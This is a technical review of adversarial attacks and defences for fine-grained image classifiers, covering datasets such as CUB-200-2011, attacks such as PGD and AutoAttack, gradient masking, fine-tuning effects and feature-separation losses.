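# Adversarial robustness of fine-grained image classifiers without adversarial training

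## Fine-grained recognition and adversarial attacks

Fine-grained recognition is the task of sorting images into classes within one broad category, such as species of bird or models of car. The neural networks that do this, like other image classifiers, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels them. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked images with their correct labels. This takes a lot of computation and makes the network worse at classifying ordinary images, so several research groups have looked for defences that don't train on attacked images. Some of these defences use the fact that, in fine-grained data, a few small regions of the image, such as a bird's beak, carry most of the information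 that separates one class from another.

### Classes that look alike

Wei, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, place fine-grained recognition between generic recognition, which separates categories that look quite different, such as birds, dogs and fruit, and instance-level recognition, which identifies an individual, such as one person's face. Fine-grained recognition is difficult because its classes share the general appearance of their broad category and so differ only slightly, while photographs within a class vary widely in pose, scale and rotation. In generic recognition, the differences between classes are large and the variation within each class is small.

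Dog breeds show both difficulties. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues point out in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization* that the basset hound and the bloodhound have very similar faces but different colours, while the Japanese spaniel and the papillon have similar colours but different faces. No single feature therefore distinguishes every pair of breeds. Dogs of the same breed may also differ in age, coat colour, and whether their owners have clipped or dressed them.

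Aircraft are rigid and so vary less in shape, but their classes can look even more alike. Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013) note in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* that Boeing 737 variants differ mostly in length, which is hard to judge from one photograph, so counting windows may be the best way to tell them apart. The classifier they tried, which predates the spread of deep learning in this field, recognised 94.1% of Eurofighter Typhoons but 6.1% of Boeing 737-300s.

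Accuracy has since risen a great deal. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) classified birds with 91.64% accuracy using the internal features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, do less well. Qwen2.5-VL answered 74.04% of multiple-choice questions on the same bird dataset correctly, and Yu and colleagues conclude that such models still lag behind networks built for fine-grained work.

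Four datasets recur in this field.

| Dataset | Classes | Images | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 11,788 | 5,994 | 5,794 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 car models | 16,185 | 8,144 | 8,041 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 aircraft variants | 10,000 | 6,667 | 3,333 |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 dog breeds | 20,580 | 12,000 | 8,580 |

The splits for birds, cars and aircraft are those in *Learning to Navigate for Fine-grained Classification* (2018). For dogs, Khosla and colleagues used 100 images per breed for training and the rest for testing. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has only about 30 training images per species, but it also has annotations for 15 body parts and 312 attributes. A class in Stanford Cars usually combines a model with its production year, such as the 2012 Tesla Model S. Krause, Deng and colleagues counted 197 classes in *Collecting a Large-Scale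 Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, one more than the commonly used version has. In FGVC-Aircraft, a class is a variant, which Maji and colleagues obtained by merging models that look the same from the outside. The Boeing 737-700 variant covers 87 models.

Accuracy on CUB and Stanford Dogs may look better than it is, because most networks are pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, and some test images may have been in that training set. The Stanford Dogs photographs come from ImageNet, and Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) warn in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* that their bird images overlap with it too.

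### How an attack works

The formal definition of an adversarial example starts from an image that the classifier gets right. Let $g$ be a classifier that gives each image a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score, and let $x$ be an image that $g$ correctly assigns to class $c$. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020) give in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an altered image $z$ is an adversarial example if

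$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad \|z-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $z$ must also be a valid image. The expression $\|z-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. (Other distances are possible, but this one is the most common in work on fine-grained data.) Since image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. Under a budget of 8/255 no value may move by more than 8 steps, though every value in the image may move at once. Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, attacked bird and car classifiers at 2/255 and 8/255.

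A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change makes the model's error worse. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every value by the full budget in that direction, in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

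$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

$x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $L$ the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ is the projection onto it. If a step moves a pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, the projection moves it back to the edge of the allowed range.

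At the larger budget, Nakka and Salzmann run PGD for 10 steps of 2/255. A pixel value that moved the same way at every step would travel 20/255, but the projection limits the total change to 8/255, which the value reaches at the fourth step. The remaining steps matter for values whose best direction changes along the way. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD on single images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

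The other attacks that matter for fine-grained classifiers are these:

- Basic iterative method (BIM): repeats FGSM in small steps, starting from the unaltered image.
- Momentum iterative method (MIM): adds to BIM a running, decaying sum of past gradients, which keeps the steps in a steadier direction.
- Transfer attack: computes the adversarial examples on a substitute model and then uses them on the target, whose gradients the attacker does not need.
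- AutoAttack: runs a fixed set of four attacks, namely two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.
- Adaptive attack: takes aim at the whole defended system, including the defence itself.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no manual tuning. It gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two of more than 50 published models, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models.

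An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker has chosen. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet because labeling a German shepherd as a Doberman may not be a meaningful error there. That error matters on Stanford Dogs, where the task is to tell breeds apart, so an untargeted attack is a fair test of a fine-grained classifier.

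### Accuracy under attack, and how it can mislead

Yu and colleagues measured the clean accuracy (on unaltered test images) and robust accuracy (under a stated attack and budget) of EVA-CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures from the web. A white-box PGD attack on its features cut accuracy on CUB from 88.95% to 24.94%. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 everyday categories, the same kind of attack cut accuracy from 93.05% to 50.76%. Two other encoders showed a similar gap between the datasets. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels did not, and kept 73.85% accuracy on CUB and 72.15% on CIFAR-100. Therefore, not every network is more fragile on fine-grained data than on generic data.

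Robust accuracy has to be reported with the attack used to measure it. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists results for a single network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten everyday classes, at a budget of 8/256. The network's robust accuracy was 63.93% under FGSM, 52.42% under 20-step PGD and 48.77% under AutoAttack. Any attack can miss adversarial examples, so each figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

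The limit can be very loose when a defence causes gradient masking, that is, when it makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This can happen by accident. The usual training loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability computed from the scores. If the model gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, all the other probabilities are almost 0, every term vanishes, and rounding in the computer turns the gradient into exactly zero. Multiplying all scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein found it in a published CIFAR-10 defence: the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD had nothing to follow.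 Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work again.

The best-known sign of gradient masking is a transfer attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one. A white-box attacker has all the information a transfer attacker has and more, so it should do at least as well. If an attacker can find adversarial examples with a substitute model's gradients but not with the target model's own, the target's gradients are at fault, since the examples exist. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and robust accuracy that stays above zero however large the perturbation budget is. They caution that a defence may mask gradients without showing any of these signs.

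They also found that seven of nine defences claiming robustness to white-box attacks at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part. One of their techniques, backward pass differentiable approximation, replaces a step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation, but only while computing the gradient. Another, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many random draws when a defence alters the image or the network at random. Both are now common in adaptive attacks.

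### Adversarial training and the methods that avoid it

Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, in practice by running PGD on each training image, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that the method relies on gradient masking, and researchers who propose defences for bird and car classifiers compare their methods with it. Adversarial training is slow because every step includes an attack. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhao and colleagues, it took 199 minutes, compared with 24 for standard training. It also lowered clean accuracy from 94.40% to 82.57%, while raising robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to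 48.77%. Training on one-step FGSM images cuts the time to 40 minutes, but it can fail abruptly. One such network reached 37.67% under AutoAttack at its best and fell to 0% by the end of training.

A defence avoids adversarial training if the classifier is never trained on attacked images. Such defences include changes to the network's architecture, extra loss terms computed from clean images alone, and any processing applied only when the trained model classifies an image. The method of Nakka and Salzmann qualifies because its added loss terms need only ordinary photographs and their labels. When researchers combine such a method with adversarial training, the robustness of the combination is weak evidence of how robust the method is on its own.

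Defences that add attention terms to adversarial training are the borderline case. An attention map is a grid of weights showing how much each image location counts towards the decision. In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018) compared such maps before and after a one-step attack on 38,245 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly. The five most heavily weighted grid cells overlapped less with their original positions when the attack succeeded (0.393, where 1 is a perfect match) than when it failed (0.574). They therefore added two terms to the training loss. The rectification term pushes the network to use all the relevant regions by maximising the change in its prediction when the attended area is masked. The preservation term penalises differences between the attention maps of a clean image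 and its attacked copy.

The preservation term requires an attacked copy of the image, and Wu and colleagues classify their method as adversarial training. Their results depend heavily on which attacked images are used in training. On handwritten digits, with training images from PGD, the attention terms raised accuracy under 100-step PGD only from 88.37% to 90.09%. With training images from a weaker attack, accuracy under the same test rose from 0.36% to 71.60%, though part of that gain may come from a second round of attack they also added. On CIFAR-10, again with the weaker training attack, the full method reached 0.36% accuracy under 20-step PGD. That test used a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the usual 8/255.

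## Why visually similar classes may help the attacker

Nakka and Salzmann expect the similarity between fine-grained classes to make the attacker's job easier. The argument behind this has three steps:

1. Images of similar classes have similar features, so they lie close together in the network's feature space, the space of internal vectors into which it maps images or image regions.
2. Where two classes lie close together, the decision boundary between them runs close to the images of both.
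3. If the boundary is close to an image, a small perturbation is enough to push the image across it.

On this argument, a classifier that separates two species of albatross should be easier to fool than one that separates albatrosses from trucks.

### The argument on a linear classifier

The argument takes an exact form for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Each class $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and its score is $g_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. Take an image $x$ of class $c$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap between the scores of $c$ and a rival class $j$ by $(w_c - w_j)\cdot\delta$. If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can reduce the gap by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. Moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$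 in the harmful direction achieves this, so on a linear classifier the one-step FGSM attack is already the best possible. The label flips when the reduction equals the gap. The smallest budget that works is therefore

$$\varepsilon^* = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_c(x) - g_j(x)}{\|w_c - w_j\|_1},$$

where $\|w_c - w_j\|_1$ is that sum of absolute differences. (The formula ignores the rule that pixel values must stay within the valid range.)

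Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the weight sum is 100 for every pair of classes. If the score for "black-footed albatross" exceeds the score for "truck" by 6, the attacker needs a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255, to get the label "truck". If it exceeds the score for another albatross by only 1, the attacker needs 0.01, or about 2.5/255. An untargeted attack needs only the smaller of these budgets. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can get the label of the other albatross but not "truck", and with 2/255 the attacker can get neither. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the average weight is less than 0.0007. Changing any one value has almost no effect, and the attack works because all the small changes shift the score difference in the same direction.

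The argument can fail because training can change both numbers in the fraction. Similarity between classes may shrink the gap, but training rewards the classifier for telling similar classes apart, so it may learn weights that enlarge small differences. Suppose that training raises the gap between the two albatrosses from 1 to 6. If it does so by multiplying every weight by six, the weight sum rises to 600 and the attacker still needs only 0.01. If the weight sum rises only to 200, the attacker needs 0.03. If it rises to 1,200, the attacker needs only 0.005, so the image is easier to attack than before despite the larger gap.

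In a deep network, the gradient replaces the weights and varies from image to image, so the formula is only approximate and holds only for small changes. The gap between the scores and their sensitivity to the pixels still matter. Closeness in feature space is relevant to the gap but gives little information about the sensitivity.

If any classifier gives two images different labels, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The distances from the two images to their nearest boundaries therefore add up to no more than the largest difference between the images at any single pixel value. This limit rules out very little in practice, because photographs of two similar birds usually differ in pose and background, which puts the limit far above 8/255. Experiments are needed to show whether similar classes help the attacker.

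### What attacks change in images of birds

Nakka and Salzmann examined which image regions a network relied on when an attack succeeded. They used PGD to attack four photographs of the black-footed albatross on two networks whose design shows which regions led to a decision. One, an attentional pooling network, computes an attention map for each class. The other, ProtoPNet, compares image regions with prototypes, learned feature vectors that each represent a typical region of one class.

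The attentional pooling network labelled all four attacked images as Laysan albatross, a closely related species. On unaltered images of both species, it attends most to the beak, and the two beaks look alike. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that the attack needs only a minimal perturbation in such a case. ProtoPNet also misclassified all four images, but with varying labels. In one image, the problem was again the beak. In another, the network matched the wing to a beak prototype. In the other two, it matched the background, such as water, to a prototype that resembles the backgrounds of many other classes.

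Only the errors that involve the beak support the argument from similarity, because a network that has learned to use water as evidence is vulnerable no matter how different its classes look. Four images of one species also cannot show how common either kind of error is, and there is no comparison with a generic dataset. Nakka and Salzmann add a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the prototypes of 12 bird species, in which ProtoPNet's prototypes are poorly separated, but t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably. Based on their diagnosis, they designed a defence that separates the prototypes of different classes and reduces the influence of the background.

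Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, looked instead at attributes, such as "blue head" or "red belly". They fine-tuned ResNet-152, a convolutional network, on CUB and on Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2), which has 50 animal classes, such as zebras and pandas. They attacked it with BIM, which applies FGSM repeatedly. They also trained a classifier that predicts attributes from the network's features and picks the class whose attributes match best.

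At a budget of 0.01, the accuracy of the ordinary classifier fell from 81% to 31% on birds and from 93.5% to 70.5% on the AWA2 animals. The larger drop on birds would be expected if visually similar classes help the attacker. However, the attribute-based classifier lost about 20 percentage points on each dataset.

Gulshad and colleagues then looked at the images misclassified because of the attack, and compared how far the predicted attributes had moved with the distance between the attributes of the correct class and those of the wrong class. On AWA2 the predicted attributes moved less than the distance between the classes, while on birds the two distances were similar. They conclude that attributes must change more to cause an error on birds. They argue that bird species share many attributes, so an attack has to alter many of them, whereas a few changes can turn one coarse class into another.

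The measurements support a weaker conclusion, because they compare the movement with the distance between classes. Bird species have similar attributes, so a small change in attributes may move an image all the way from one species to another. BIM also keeps raising the loss for its remaining steps after the label flips, so the final change in attributes may be larger than the change needed for an error. Gulshad and colleagues computed the attack on the ordinary classifier, so their test of the attribute-based classifier is closer to a transfer attack than to a white-box one. The attribute-based classifier's smaller loss of accuracy may partly reflect a weaker attack.

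A third kind of evidence comes from universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. Shafiee and Elhamifar, in *Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models*, argue that one pattern cannot exploit the small differences between fine-grained classes. They tested this on zero-shot models, which use lists of attributes to recognise even classes for which they have no training images. Their own attack learns one pattern $u_a$ for each attribute $a$, such as "red wing", and combines the patterns into one perturbation for each class $c$:

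$$e_c = \sum_a \omega_a^c\, u_a.$$

The weight $\omega_a^c$ lies between −1 and 1 and depends on how strongly the attribute is associated with the class. The attacker then adds $e_c$ to every image of class $c$.

Shafiee and Elhamifar report the fooling rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the model to misclassify. In their first test on CUB, they limited the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 6. Against DAZLE, one of their four models, the attribute-based attack had a fooling rate of 96% on images from classes seen in training, compared with 35% for UAP and 27% for GAP, two standard universal attacks. The attribute-based attack had the highest fooling rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of four models and three datasets.

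The best shared attack came much closer to the attribute-based attack when Shafiee and Elhamifar limited the change to any single pixel value, which is the usual kind of budget. At a limit of 0.06, GAP fooled DAZLE on 89% of the CUB images, compared with 98% for the attribute-based attack. GAP was the better attack in 4 of the 12 cases, including one on birds. However, UAP fooled each of the four models on at most 18% of the birds from classes seen in training. How well a shared perturbation works on birds therefore depends on both the attack and the kind of limit.

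The comparison also favours the attribute-based attack because it uses the class of each image and has a separate perturbation for every class, while the shared attacks use one perturbation for all images. Shafiee and Elhamifar tested a version that combines the attribute patterns with equal weights, and it did worse, so the choice of weights for each class matters. But their baselines don't include a perturbation for each class that ignores attributes, so the advantage may come from knowing the class rather than from using attributes.

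Their figures for the shared attacks also fit the argument from similarity. For classes seen in training, both shared attacks fooled a larger share of birds than of AWA2 animals on all four models and under both kinds of limit. UAP, for example, fooled 35% of birds and 9% of AWA2 animals on DAZLE when the overall size was 6. (Shafiee and Elhamifar call AWA2 fine-grained, while Gulshad and colleagues call it coarse. Its classes certainly differ more than bird species do.)

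These three studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Nakka and Salzmann identified the regions that a network relies on, Gulshad and colleagues measured how far attributes move, and Shafiee and Elhamifar measured whether one pattern works on many images. A network can amplify a tiny change in pixels into a large change in attributes, so the large shifts found in bird attributes are compatible with a decision boundary that is very close in pixels. A shared pattern may fail because every image needs a different one, even if each needs only a small change. None of the studies measured the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted class, which is the quantity the argument concerns.

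### Fine-tuning as another explanation

Besides having more similar classes than generic datasets, fine-grained datasets are smaller, so researchers usually fine-tune a pretrained network on them. In the experiment by Gulshad and colleagues, CUB had about 27 training images per class and AWA2 had about 444. Fine-tuning on little data could therefore be the cause of the weakness on birds.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked robustness during fine-tuning by attacking each model at many points with 15-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. They started from ViT-Base, a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images, and applied seven fine-tuning methods, ranging from training only the final classification layer (linear probing) to updating every parameter. Several methods in between update only a small share of the parameters, such as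 BitFit, which changes only the bias terms. The datasets included CUB, Stanford Dogs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, a collection of 256 everyday categories.

On Caltech-256, accuracy on clean images reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The images and classes did not change, so the similarity of the classes cannot explain the fall. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the network's growing use of features that predict the label well but that small perturbations can easily alter.

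They then plotted the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy that each method reached, and scored each method by the area under its curve. A higher score means a better compromise between the two.

| Dataset | Kind | Lowest score of 7 methods | Highest score of 7 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | generic | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | generic | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| CUB | fine-grained | 0.07 | 0.15 |
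| CIFAR-100 | generic | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Stanford Dogs | fine-grained | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Li and colleagues suggest that robustness fell steeply on CUB and Stanford Dogs as accuracy approached its maximum partly because the classes differ only slightly. But it also fell steeply on Caltech-256, whose classes are not similar. Although its classes are more similar, CUB scored higher than CIFAR-100 with all seven methods. The number of training images does not explain this either, since CUB has about 30 per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. CIFAR-100's images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which may have lowered its scores.

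Li and colleagues also describe a simplified two-class model that helps explain how an accurate classifier can be fragile. Each image has $d$ weak features, which are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean $+\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other. A classifier that averages all the features is right at least 99% of the time if $\eta$ is at least $2.33/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.023 for 10,000 features. By the formula for linear classifiers, shifting every feature by that amount toward the other class brings a typical image to the boundary. Similar classes may make a network fragile in the same way, because no single feature separates them and the network has to add up many weak ones.

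The model does not support Li and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning makes this worse. They calculate that when fine-tuning adjusts $k$ weights, the requirement falls to $2.33/\sqrt{k+d}$, so a fully fine-tuned network can rely on weaker features. In their set-up, however, adjusting all the weights doubles each one, which changes no decision, so the requirement stays at $2.33/\sqrt{d}$. Their calculation is wrong because it counts the same features twice as if they were independent.

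Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested more datasets in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels with seven versions trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. The datasets included aircraft, cars, food, flowers and pets, but not CUB or Stanford Dogs. In one set of tests, they froze the pretrained network and trained only a final layer for each dataset. The results below are for the network trained with labels, under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.25. The paper gives no unit for the budget, but it is presumably out of 255.

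| Dataset | Kind | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | fine-grained | 47.10% | 1.60% | 3% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | fine-grained | 44.89% | 1.61% | 4% |
| Food | fine-grained | 69.05% | 11.30% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | generic | 73.86% | 19.09% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | generic | 91.40% | 36.92% | 40% |
| Flowers | fine-grained | 90.59% | 36.97% | 41% |
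| Pets | fine-grained | 92.06% | 52.20% | 57% |
| Caltech-101 | generic | 90.25% | 58.96% | 65% |

At a budget of 1, robust accuracy fell to about 3% or less on every dataset, so the datasets can be compared only at the smaller budget. There, the fine-grained datasets span almost the whole range. The cat and dog breeds in Pets look alike, yet the network kept more of its accuracy on them than on CIFAR-10, probably because ImageNet contains many dog breeds and the network had already learned to separate them. The network had its lowest clean accuracy on cars and aircraft, and it also lost the most accuracy there. This suggests that robustness depends on how well a particular network separates the classes, and that how similar the classes look to people is a poor guide to this.

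Fine-tuning the whole network raised robustness in this benchmark. Under 18 attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image, average accuracy rose from 9.82% to 45.40% on aircraft and from 9.56% to 55.47% on cars. Averaged over all models and datasets, these attacks removed 60% of the frozen networks' accuracy and 49% of the fine-tuned networks' accuracy. The averages combine attacks of very different strength. With frozen features on aircraft, the network trained with labels had 36.01% accuracy under an attack that changes a single pixel and 0% under three others.

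Only these averages are usable, because the detailed results for the fine-tuned networks contain an error. The captions of all nine tables name the aircraft dataset, whichever dataset the table covers. All nine also have the same rows for the per-image attacks, which repeat the results for the frozen networks on aircraft. For Barlow Twins, a self-supervised model, those rows average 16.29%, but the aircraft table reports an average of 39.62%. The reported averages probably come from the correct data, but a reader cannot recompute them.

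The two 2025 studies are compatible because Çağatan and colleagues compared frozen and fully fine-tuned networks at the end of training, while Li and colleagues tracked each network throughout training. Li and colleagues found that full fine-tuning gave a better compromise than linear probing on all five datasets, although most methods that update only a few parameters did better still. Fine-tuning therefore has a large effect on robustness that depends on the method and on when training stops, but it does not by itself explain the weakness on fine-grained data.

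Çağatan and colleagues also measured the distances between and within classes in the features of their CIFAR-10 models, both frozen and fine-tuned, and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. They tested only one generic dataset, so the result may not carry over to birds or cars. Still, it is evidence against the idea that an attacker needs only a small perturbation when classes have close features, which the linear example had already put in doubt.

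### Which wrong label the attack produces

If an image's nearest decision boundaries are those with visually similar classes, attacks should succeed more often on fine-grained data, and the errors should go to sibling classes, such as another albatross. Evidence that attacks succeed more often is not evidence that the errors go to siblings, or the reverse.

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, attacked adversarially trained networks on six general datasets and counted how often images of each class received each wrong label. Most errors were between classes that resemble each other or belong to the same broad group. Networks confused cats with dogs and the digit 6 with the digit 8, but almost never mistook a dog for a truck. When one class was often mistaken for another, the reverse was also common.

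The same study shows that having a visually similar class in the dataset does not by itself make a class vulnerable. Automobiles resemble trucks, yet they were the most robust CIFAR-10 class in all 20 combinations of five attacks and four training methods, while cats were the least robust. Under PGD, the network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues classified 71.6% of automobiles and 25.3% of cats correctly. Tian and colleagues also found that changing the image background improved the robustness of the weakest class. This fits the albatross images in which ProtoPNet matched the water.

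Tian and colleagues examined only adversarially trained networks and used no fine-grained benchmarks. An undefended network may behave differently. PGD raises the loss on the correct class rather than minimizing the distance to a boundary, so when the budget is large compared with the distance to several boundaries, it can move the image into a class other than the closest one. In the linear example, a budget of 16/255 is enough to reach both the other albatross and the truck.

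The results on birds are mixed. Gulshad and colleagues remark that, unlike errors on CUB, errors on the coarser datasets do not necessarily go to the most similar class. But in their opening example, the attack causes a painted bunting, a small bird with a blue head and a red belly, to be classified as a herring gull. In the images that Nakka and Salzmann attacked, the attentional pooling network's wrong predictions were all sibling classes, while ProtoPNet's varied.

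Shafiee and Elhamifar found that many errors on CUB went to a few dominant classes. Their attribute-based attack made the classifier label many images of gray catbirds, arctic terns and Brandt's cormorants as painted buntings, although these species neither look like the painted bunting nor are closely related to it. They attribute this to the patterns for red breasts and red wings, which contribute the most to the attack and suit only a few species. Their attack used one perturbation per class, and attacks that perturb each image separately may spread their errors differently. If such dominant classes are common, a defence that only moves each species away from its nearest relatives would leave the classifier open to attacks that push images into the dominant classes.

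## Pushing classes apart in feature space

If attackers succeed because similar classes lie close together in feature space, a network should be harder to fool when training moves its classes apart. In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) argue that small perturbations fool image classifiers in general mainly because different classes lie close together in feature space. Defences based on this idea add a term to the training loss, or replace the loss, so that the features of each class form a tight cluster far from the others. Training needs only clean images and their labels.

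The ordinary cross-entropy loss rewards the network for scoring the correct class above the others, whether the features of that class lie close together or far apart. The losses described here act directly on the features. Researchers developed most of them on small generic images such as those in CIFAR-10, though Nakka and Salzmann also tested two of them, the triplet and prototype conformity losses, on CUB and Stanford Cars.

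### Centre loss and triplet loss

The centre loss gives each class $y$ a centre $\mu_y$, a point in feature space, and penalises the distance between the centre and the feature vector $f(x)$ of every image in the class:

$$L_{\text{centre}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(x) - \mu_y\|^2.$$

Training updates the centres along with the network. On its own, this loss has a useless solution in which the network maps every image to zero and every centre moves there too. Developers therefore combine this loss with cross-entropy, which keeps the classes apart.

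The triplet loss needs no centres. It compares an image $a$ with an image $p$ of the same class and an image $n$ of another class:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\| - \|f(a)-f(n)\| + m\big).$$

The loss is zero once the other-class image is farther from $a$ than the same-class image by at least the margin $m$. CUB's training images allow roughly a billion such triplets. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, object that building triplets makes training slow and unstable.

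### The prototype conformity loss

The loss that Mustafa and colleagues propose combines attraction and repulsion. For $k$ classes it is

$$L_{\text{PC}} = \sum_i \Big\{ \|f_i - \mu_{y_i}\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y_i}\big(\|f_i - \mu_j\| + \|\mu_{y_i} - \mu_j\|\big) \Big\},$$

where $f_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ its class. The terms work as follows:

- $\|f_i - \mu_{y_i}\|$ is the distance from the image to the centre of its own class. Lowering it tightens the cluster.
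- $\|f_i - \mu_j\|$ is the distance from the image to the centre of another class. It has a minus sign, so training increases it.
- $\|\mu_{y_i} - \mu_j\|$ is the distance between the two centres, which training also increases.

The last two are averages over all the other classes. The network learns the centres during training. Mustafa and colleagues call them prototypes, but each one represents a whole class rather than a typical image region as in ProtoPNet.

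They add this loss to the cross-entropy and apply both at several depths of the network, through small side branches that reduce the feature dimension. Robust accuracy rose as they applied the loss at more layers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy alone had 0.01% robust accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Adding the conformity loss at the last feature layer raised this to 13.56%, at the last two layers to 20.70%, and at the last three to 27.23%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.80% to 90.45%.

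Their justification uses the adversarial polytope of an image $x$, which is the set of feature vectors that the network produces for all perturbations of $x$ within a budget $\varepsilon$. If the polytopes of two images from different classes overlap, some perturbed version of one image has the same features as some perturbed version of the other, and no classifier working from those features can label both correctly. They conclude that reducing the overlap makes attacks less successful.

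They also state a condition for guaranteed robustness. Let $\lambda$ be the greatest distance from the centre of such a region to its edge. If the closest images of different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart in feature space, the regions cannot meet, and a decision boundary can run between them. The condition is sound, but $\lambda$ depends on how sensitive the network is to pixel changes, and no term in the conformity loss limits that sensitivity.

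### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang and colleagues use the formula of the centre loss but fix the centres before training starts. All centres have the same length, which the developer chooses, and point in directions that make the smallest angle between any two of them as large as possible. Because the centres cannot move, the network cannot collapse everything to zero, and the loss works without cross-entropy. At test time the network picks the class with the nearest centre.

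They argue for this loss on the grounds that robust learning seems to need more data than ordinary learning, and new data are expensive. They show that cross-entropy loss lets features spread thinly through feature space, and they expect that packing the same images into dense clusters will give the network enough neighbouring examples to learn robust decisions. However, the attacker changes the image in pixel space, where the examples are as sparse as before.

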